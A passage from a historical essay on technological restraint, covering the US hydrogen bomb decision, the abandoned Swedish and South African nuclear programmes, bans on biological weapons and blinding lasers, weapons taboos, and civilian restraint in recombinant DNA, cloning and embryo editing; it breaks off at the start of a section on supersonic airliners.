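In private, Oppenheimer made a bolder claim. He told the physicist Luis Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would build the Super if the United States did and would not if it didn't. Bundy, who later became his friend, concluded that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope. Galison and Bernstein point out that committee members had supported slower work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why they turned against it only when others demanded a crash programme.

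The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. On 31 January 1950, President Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for seven minutes. According to an account that Bundy traces to an aide of the secretary of state, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone agreed that they could, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice." The same day, he told the public in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would continue.

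He meant that refusing would have unacceptable consequences, but the Russians' ability to build the bomb isn't enough to show that. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, had recognized this in November. Strauss asked him in writing whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss also asked whether America could safely go without one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in turn whether America could safely live with the international situation it had helped to create.

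### What the Soviets were doing

German Goncharov, who worked on the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, used newly opened Russian archives to reconstruct the Soviet side of the race. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) dates the first Soviet interest to 1945, when spies began to report on American work. A small group of theorists started calculations in 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, handed over a detailed description of American ideas, and that June the Soviet government ordered a study of whether such a bomb was feasible. Scientists recommended further work in June 1949, but according to Goncharov, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, made no new administrative decisions about it until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing the project, and on 26 February the government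 ordered the bomb built.

Gorelik (2020), in *Different minds in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, is less hopeful. He dates the start of a Soviet crash programme to June 1948 and quotes Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who joined it that month and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. Sakharov believed that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it at once. He knew the Soviet weapons programme from inside, but as a young physicist he was far from Stalin's own deliberations.

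Both historians may be largely right. The Soviets were seriously studying the bomb before Truman decided to build it, and they committed to building it just afterward. The timing suggests that his announcement hurried them, but not that they would have stopped at studies if he had announced that the United States wouldn't build it. Sakharov's testimony makes that hard to believe.

American tests hurried Soviet designers further. After the first full-scale American test in November 1952, Beria told his scientists to make every effort. They exploded their own first device in August 1953, but it yielded only about 400 kilotons and they could not easily enlarge the design. Goncharov recounts that an enormous American explosion in March 1954 convinced them that an effective method existed, and that they had found it by the end of April. They tested it in November 1955. A 1990 article reprinted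 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from American tests also gave other countries essential technical information, though Goncharov puts more weight on the news of the explosion than on its debris.

So the United States partly created the rival whose progress it gave as its reason. A developer who relies on the factual premise that someone else will build the technology has to predict what others would do if it held back. The developer can easily look instead at what they are doing while it races ahead, proves the technology is possible and leaks some of the method.

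Even if the Soviet Union was certain to build a hydrogen bomb, an American crash programme was justified only if coming second would be a disaster. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, compared the two countries' tests. In Bundy's summary, York argued that the Americans could have done nothing until the Soviet test of 1953 and still had time to match it, protected meanwhile by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

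Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because no president could have escaped severe political damage if he had renounced the bomb alone and the Soviets had then tested one. He thought Truman chose correctly from the options he had, but that he had too few. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have let theoretical work continue. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting such a ban, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. The officials who prepared the decision never studied the idea, and neither government ever raised an alternative with the other. Bundy blamed secrecy, haste and the two American camps' dislike of each other.

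This was mainly a failure of reasons. Truman did what he judged best, so his will didn't fail, but he and his advisers decided without asking whether a verifiable agreement was possible. Whether coordination also failed depends on what Stalin wanted. If he would have preferred neither country having hydrogen bombs to both having them, the two governments missed an agreement that each would have welcomed. If Sakharov was right about him, an agreement was probably impossible, though an American offer would have been an easy way to find out.

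### "Technically sweet"

Truman ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe recalled that there was no clear technical programme in January 1950, and that later calculations undermined much of the optimism. Teller toured the country looking for recruits. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Fermi refused to work on the bomb and said he hoped it would not work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked as if it would work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project.

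Oppenheimer explained himself in 1954, at the hearing that ended in the loss of his security clearance. He testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He said that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He thought this had happened with the atomic bomb, which agrees with what Rotblat heard from his curious colleagues.

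Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* instead attributes Oppenheimer's change of mind largely to a new belief that a Soviet bomb was inevitable. The two explanations are compatible, since a design that worked for Americans would work for Russians too. That was new evidence and a good reason to reconsider a policy of restraint, but the elegance of the design was not. Oppenheimer and the majority had objected in 1949 mostly to what the bomb would do if it worked, and a better design only made that objection more urgent. If the design's sweetness moved him, he treated evidence that the bomb could be built as if it settled whether it should be. In that case, he may also have shown a failure of will in Richard Holton's sense, since he had resolved against the weapon while the design was poor and gave way when it became attractive.

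Hans Bethe also opposed the crash programme but ended up working on the bomb. Looking back, he said his path had seemed quite logical, but "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist" (*Hans in War and Peace*, Physics Today).

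## Which weapons have states given up or declined to build?

Four years before Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, his government proposed that no country should own atomic weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union rejected his plan, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

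Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two lessons that scholars have drawn from this episode. One is that the shock of the bomb led powerful people, from about 1944 to 1951, to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The other is that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both are plausible, but a fairer offer might still have failed, since Stalin had ordered his own crash programme in August 1945.

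After that, each government had to decide for itself whether to build nuclear weapons. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that states have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some of those states had barely begun, but Sweden came close to having the bomb and South Africa had it, so their cases are more informative.

### Sweden

A couple of weeks after Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the country's defence research agency how Sweden might use the new technology. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how the agency and a government-controlled company then planned a civilian nuclear industry that could also supply an arsenal. They chose heavy-water reactors fuelled with natural uranium, which Sweden had. These reactors could make plutonium for weapons without enriched uranium from the United States. By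 1955 the agency had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had plutonium, and its scientists were aiming for 100 tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years, though it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a supply of heavy water.

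Sweden's commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954, and the Conservative Party soon agreed. In a 1957 poll, 40% of Swedes were in favour and 36% against. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, was also in favour at first, but the issue split his party. Inga Thorsson, the head of its women's federation, walked out of a 1956 party board meeting in protest.

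Sweden gradually gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Tage Erlander persuaded the board of his Social Democratic party to put off a decision until 1958. His government then offered parliament a choice between research on designing a weapon and research on protecting Sweden from other countries' weapons, and parliament funded the protection research. A party committee later advised waiting until at least the mid-1960s and ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons, though the defence research agency went on studying bomb designs in the name of protection. In August 1968 Sweden signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

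Erlander's stated reasons in 1956 were that the government did not yet know enough about production and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. Both sides could accept these reasons because supporters could keep preparing and opponents could keep campaigning. By 1961 he had changed his mind about the weapon itself, and he told his foreign minister that acquiring it would make Sweden more vulnerable.

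Jonter gives several reasons for the change. Public opinion turned, and by 1965, 17% of Swedes were in favour of nuclear weapons and 69% were against. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried about paying for its new fighter. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which made a different type of reactor cheaper to run. That type was a harder source of weapons material, and buyers of the fuel had to promise not to use it for bombs. Swedish commanders also came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected Sweden. A secret American document from 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden, but there is no evidence that anyone told the Swedes.

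Even so, Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skill. That can't be tested, but the dates support part of the claim. In 1957 the military was united and more of the public supported the bomb than opposed it, so if parliament had voted then, Sweden might well have built one. Erlander's delays gave people time to find reasons against it.

Sweden has still not built nuclear weapons, but its attitude to them has changed a good deal since it joined NATO in 2024. In January 2026 its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, revealed very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation (Breaking Defense, 2026). That same month, an article in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter argued that Swedes must discuss nuclear weapons of their own, and an intense debate followed (OSW, 2026). Swedish and French officials held their first meeting on nuclear cooperation in April (Swedish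 Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026). The next step, in November, was a joint exercise without actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

Sweden is still very unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. *Nordic Nukes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that any Nordic country that wanted one would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, invest for decades and find a political consensus that none of them has. Sweden also says it does not intend to host other countries' nuclear weapons in peacetime.

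### South Africa

South Africa went further than Sweden with fewer resources. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later dismantled the bombs, writes that the programme began in 1971 as a study of explosives for peaceful uses. In April 1978 the government approved a three-phase strategy of deterrence. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling the United States and others privately. If they still did not step in, it would consider a public announcement or an underground test. A pilot plant near Pretoria enriched the uranium, and by 1989 South Africa had six complete devices. The programme cost less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives each device an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

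van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, used archives and interviews to trace who wanted these weapons. The white minority government feared the Cuban troops whom the Soviet Union supported in Angola, and it could not count on foreign help because so much of the world condemned apartheid. In 1988 the state arms company, Armscor, still wanted to develop the arsenal further. A foreign ministry memorandum from that September argued against it, asking against whom anyone could use such a weapon in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". It pointed out that the secret deterrent had stopped neither sanctions nor attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the exiled liberation movement.

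F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, asked for a review of the nuclear weapons programme almost at once and ordered it shut down in November. He signed the authorization, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), on 26 February 1990. Technicians began taking the first device apart that July. South Africa joined the non-proliferation treaty in July 1991 and finished returning the uranium from the bombs to storage that September.

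The public learned of all this only in March 1993. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, de Klerk (1993) told parliament that Cuban forces were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War had ended, so the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to foreign relations. He also expected the treaty to bring advantages in nuclear trade. A secret CIA brief written the next day, *South Africa* (1993), interpreted the announcement as an attempt to end scrutiny of the programme at home and abroad.

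Many people suspected another motive, that white leaders did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. Niel Barnard, then the intelligence chief, later said that this was an important reason. Stumpf said that it was not de Klerk's. MacKinnon (2025), in *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, reports that Möser's book makes the end of the Cold War the main cause, and that Möser found no evidence for the other motive in the archives or his interviews. But the article by van Wyk and Möser cites a memorandum of November 1989, according to which the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC took power. The memorandum shows that the idea was circulating among officials when de Klerk made his decision, though it is not evidence of his own thinking.

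De Klerk's 1993 speech gave only strategic and diplomatic reasons for giving up the bomb. Long afterwards, he said he had felt misgivings since he first learned of it as a minister, and had thought it "unspeakable" that South Africa could destroy a neighbour's city. He may have had both kinds of reasons, but the moral explanation is more flattering and came later.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency spent 21 months checking that South Africa had declared everything. They had to reconstruct some twenty years of production, and the plant's waste cylinders contained far more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, than the weapons material did. They were satisfied in 1993, and South Africa has had no nuclear weapons since. However, it has kept much of its highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to make. Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium,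 Netwerk24 Says* (2024) reported that the country had declared its stock to the agency, and MacKinnon notes that American officials have tried and failed to get South Africa to give it up.

The United States treated Sweden and South Africa very differently. It sold Sweden cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden did not use it for weapons, and gained influence over the Swedish programme. It cut off South Africa's fuel in the 1970s, and Stumpf thinks this pushed his government towards the bomb and ended what little influence Washington had. As a senior official in the South African programme, he had some interest in blaming outsiders, but he also acknowledges other causes of the bomb, above all the government's own racial policies.

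### Biological weapons

The United States made weapons from anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases for more than twenty years. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed live germs upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys, and many of the animals died. The tests convinced American officials that germs could kill people over a very large area.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, wanted to cut the programme. Meselson argued that it was not in a nuclear-armed country's interest to perfect a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy.

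On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. He said publicly that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and privately told his speechwriter William Safire that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker found that officials doubted the weapons' military value and feared their spread, and that Nixon also hoped to soften criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

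Nixon privately argued, much as six of Truman's advisers had argued against the hydrogen bomb, that a country need not match a rival's weapon if it can retaliate just as well by other means. The argument may have succeeded this time because the generals had less to lose.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western negotiators accepted these terms partly because the Soviets would not admit inspectors, and partly because they thought biological weapons mattered little to countries with nuclear weapons.

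Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders had founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Meselson, who investigated for the American government, found this explanation plausible. He later led the team that disproved it by showing that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

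In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace the programme's expansion to scientists and officers who persuaded the leadership that new genetic techniques would yield better weapons. Many of those involved also assumed that the Americans were cheating. They were wrong, but without inspections the United States had no good way to prove it. Mutual inspections might have ended the programme if that belief kept it going, but if the Soviet military simply wanted the weapons, inspectors could at best have exposed the programme.

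Nixon's renunciation has held in the United States, but the Soviet Union was not the only member to break the treaty. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), South Africa signed the convention on the day it opened and ratified it in 1975, but then ran a covert biological programme called Project Coast. *SA, Kazakhstan reveal sharply contrasting paths to biological weapons dismantlement* (Uhlig, 2026) compares the end of that programme in the 1990s with the dismantling of the Soviet facilities in Kazakhstan. Foreign experts supervised the work in Kazakhstan, while South Africa closed Project Coast with little outside oversight, and doubts remain about what happened to its materials and records. The same government opened its nuclear sites to inspectors "anywhere, any time", but the nuclear treaty it had joined provided for inspectors and the biological weapons convention did not.

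Nearly every country now belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectorate. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that America would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s engineers could also build portable ones that would permanently blind a person from far away. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that could injure eyes at about three kilometres. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, which it described as a device for disabling enemy optics. Human Rights Watch counted at least ten American programmes for lasers that could have blinded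 people.

Sweden, by then a leading advocate of disarmament, proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons with Switzerland in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross spent the next few years consulting eye doctors, lawyers and soldiers. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when its defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. On 13 October, states meeting in Vienna agreed to the ban in a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser that month.

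The Red Cross mainly argued that blinding soldiers permanently is needlessly cruel, because dazzling them with a laser for a few minutes already takes them out of the fight. Governments also worried that terrorists would use blinding lasers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that bans tend to work when a weapon seems horrible, armies find it of little use and few countries need to cooperate. Blinding lasers met the first two conditions well. They gave armies little that bullets did not, and American troops would have been easy targets because they relied heavily on optical sights.

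The protocol also left armies nearly everything they wanted. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently, but it does not forbid making them, and it does not cover blindness that is an incidental effect of another legitimate use. Armies have kept their rangefinders and can use lasers that dazzle. These loopholes made the ban easy to sign. The ban also came before any army had trained large numbers of soldiers to use blinding lasers and before any big industry depended on selling them.

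No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely, and more than 100 states have joined the protocol. Lasers are more commonly used to dazzle. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some Filipino sailors with a laser, and in November 2025 Britain accused a Russian spy ship of pointing lasers at its pilots. Neither case involved a known permanent injury, but a laser that dazzles at one distance may blind at a shorter one, so the protocol's distinction between dazzling and blinding is not easy to enforce.

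### Taboos

Some political scientists think that governments' decisions about weapons depend not only on usefulness but also on norms, or shared expectations about what a respectable state does. Richard Price makes this case in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). At a conference in The Hague in 1899, European governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had an effective one. The agreement did not prevent gas warfare in 1915, but the Germans defended their first large attack by pointing out that the gas had come from cylinders, not shells. Price argues that the ban had set gas apart from other weapons, so that anyone who used it had to give a justification that nobody demanded for high explosives.

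In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason, and Price accepts that it mattered, but he adds that many officers disliked gas and had neglected to prepare for it, which made it look less useful when war came. If he is right, a norm can influence what armies train for and buy years before a crisis. But the norm did not stop Iraq in the 1980s or Syria in the 2010s from using gas extensively. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last stocks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, but in July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of stepping up its use of banned chemicals in Ukraine.

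In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that could not have retaliated in kind. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo against using them. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. Tannenwald argues that pressure from protest movements and from states without the bomb helped strengthen it instead, and that by the Gulf War of 1991 American leaders hardly considered a nuclear attack a real option.

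Ordinary Americans may feel the taboo less strongly than their leaders. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and slightly more than half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Their aversion to nuclear weapons looks more like a preference they will give up for military advantage than a taboo. Tannenwald is mostly concerned with leaders, so the study does not refute her, but it suggests that a leader who broke the taboo might not face much anger at home.

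The taboo she describes also concerns using a weapon rather than building one, and nine states still have nuclear arsenals. It still bears on technological restraint, though less directly, because a weapon that leaders cannot imagine using is harder to justify building. The South African foreign ministry made this argument in 1988.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain states' behaviour mainly by their search for security and power, offer the simpler account that states give up only the weapons they do not need. De Klerk's word "superfluous" fits this view. Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons, Sweden's commanders believed they could rely on America's, and blinding lasers added little to what rifles could already do. Stumpf similarly concluded from his own programme that a state that built the bomb because of a threat may give it up when the threat goes away.

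This explanation fits much of the evidence, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because a realist can say of any abandoned weapon that the state must not have needed it. Maas describes similar reasoning in people who assume that an abandoned technology was never viable. A fairer test is whether people thought at the time that they needed the weapon, and important people did in three of the four cases. Sweden's commander-in-chief, Armscor and the American Joint Chiefs all wanted to keep the option they were about to lose. Sweden is the hardest case for the realist, because the Soviet Union was still across the Baltic in 1968 and had far more nuclear weapons than in 1954. The realist can answer that American protection had made up for this. The commanders did believe that, though nobody had promised them protection.

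The Soviet biological programme is even stronger evidence that need alone cannot explain which weapons states give up. By Nixon's reasoning, a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had no use for biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had as much reason to stop as the United States did. Instead, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The two states were in much the same position but reached opposite conclusions about what they needed.

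These governments mostly stopped because they no longer thought they had good reason to have the weapon, and hardly any gave one up while their leader still thought the country should have it. Erlander came to believe that the bomb would make Sweden less safe, and de Klerk that it was hindering South Africa. Neither had to overcome much temptation by the time he acted, so we can learn little from their examples about what a state would do if it badly wanted a weapon but judged that it should refrain.

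Sweden may yet provide a better test, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection have brought back much of the need its commanders felt in 1954. As a realist would expect, Sweden has sought nuclear protection, but it has looked to France and kept its promise not to build a bomb.

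## Which civilian technologies have been held back?

A government is usually the only customer for a weapon, so it can end a weapons programme by changing its mind. Universities, companies, patients and investors may all take an interest in a civilian technology, and some may carry on after others stop.

People may pause work on a technology, expecting to resume it, or limit the work by ruling out certain experiments, uses or places. They may also abandon it with no plan to restart. An example of one kind of restraint is poor evidence that another is possible, since scientists who will wait six months for a safety review might never agree to give up their field. The reason for stopping also matters, because it affects what would make people start again.

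### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Biologists call DNA combined from different species recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to warn him that *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories everywhere, also lives in the human gut, where a strain carrying tumour genes might spread. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not meant to put the combined DNA into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

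Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Biologists could hope to use the technique to copy and study almost any gene, and it could also be profitable. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signatories. These would mainly give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone complied, although the letter had no legal force and annoyed many biologists.

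Berg's group wanted the moratorium to last only until an international conference could assess the dangers. About 150 scientists met to do so in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a quarrelsome meeting. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now demanded an end to the moratorium. On the third evening, a lawyer alarmed the scientists by explaining how courts might hold them liable for an accident, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. The scientists became more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning, an overwhelming majority voted for the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the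 final document.

That document, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched types of experiment to four levels of containment. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at work, while at the highest they needed airlocks and had to shower on the way out. For the riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

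The Asilomar conference replaced a pause with limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued detailed guidelines based on the conference's recommendations. For some experiments, the guidelines required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills and passed none, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules.

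The fears turned out to be largely unfounded. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no danger in 1975 had been right. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, so for several years researchers followed precautions that most of them did not need. But nobody could have shown in 1975 that the precautions were unnecessary, and the conference had said that the rules should change as evidence came in.

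The moratorium is good evidence that competitive scientists can stop together without a law, even when they could gain a patent and a Nobel Prize (Berg won his in 1980). The scientists gave up fairly little, though, because the moratorium covered only some experiments, lasted seven months and was always going to end with a meeting where they would help write the rules. Berg doubted that the method would work for disputes like the one over embryo research, in which the two sides disagree about ethics and no safety test could satisfy both.

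Others objected that the scientists had settled a public question among themselves. Science for the People sent the conference an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents looked into them. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is more the idea that scientists should regulate themselves than any specific rule.

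The NIH guidelines are still in force after fifty years, but the agency plans to replace them. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would cover all biohazards, whether or not they contain recombinant DNA, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The public had until 19 October to respond.

### Human cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. In principle the same method could produce a genetic copy of a person, and a few infertile couples and grieving parents wanted one. The method was dangerous, since Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts.

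Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. That November, UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, declared that countries should not permit it, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Almost every government at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on a treaty because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The US Congress has never passed a ban, although some states have.

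Nobody has ever shown that a cloned human exists. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced one, but offered no proof. Technical difficulty partly explains the lack of human clones, but it explains less since 2018, when Chinese scientists reported cloning two monkeys. People have effectively abandoned human reproductive cloning, and many would oppose it even if it became safe, because they think it wrong to make a child as a copy of someone else. Grace finds it striking that countries barely pursue cloning or genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to refrain and might become more competitive by pursuing them. But the incentive is weaker than this suggests, because any such advantage would be decades away and most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment.

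Heritable gene editing has more to offer. A doctor would change the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, and the resulting child would pass the change on. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease could use it to have healthy children, though most can already do so by having a clinic test several embryos and choose an unaffected one. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier from 2012. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. That month, the US Congress used a clause in a spending bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it, and Congress has renewed the clause repeatedly since.

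In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection simply by washing the sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little benefit. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but set no penalty.

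Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Paul Berg and sixteen other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed a pause of perhaps five years because they thought some uses might one day be acceptable. After that, each country could allow particular uses if it gave public notice and consulted widely. A 2020 survey of national policies by the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly permitted them. Since 2015 Britain has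 licensed something close to heritable editing, a treatment that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies after this treatment.

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) lists both cloning and heritable editing among the technologies that humanity could have pursued and chose not to. Cloning fits that description, but investors have now put money into editing. In October 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked for a country that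 would allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy before research showed that editing was safe. Two other American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have similar aims. In May 2025, as interest grew, professional and industry bodies in gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined scientist can break a rule that nearly all his colleagues accept. But it did not start a race, and the response made editing embryos more dangerous to a scientist's career and freedom. The companies are a harder test, because they have capital and can choose where to work. They also say safety is the remaining obstacle. If they make editing safe, people who supported a pause only for safety reasons will have no grounds to continue it, but people who think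 it is wrong to choose a child's genes will still have theirs.

### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde the year before, and the Soviet Union was designing the Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration, had warned Kennedy that the country could lose 50,000 jobs if it stayed out. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, Boeing won the competition to build the aircraft, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of them.

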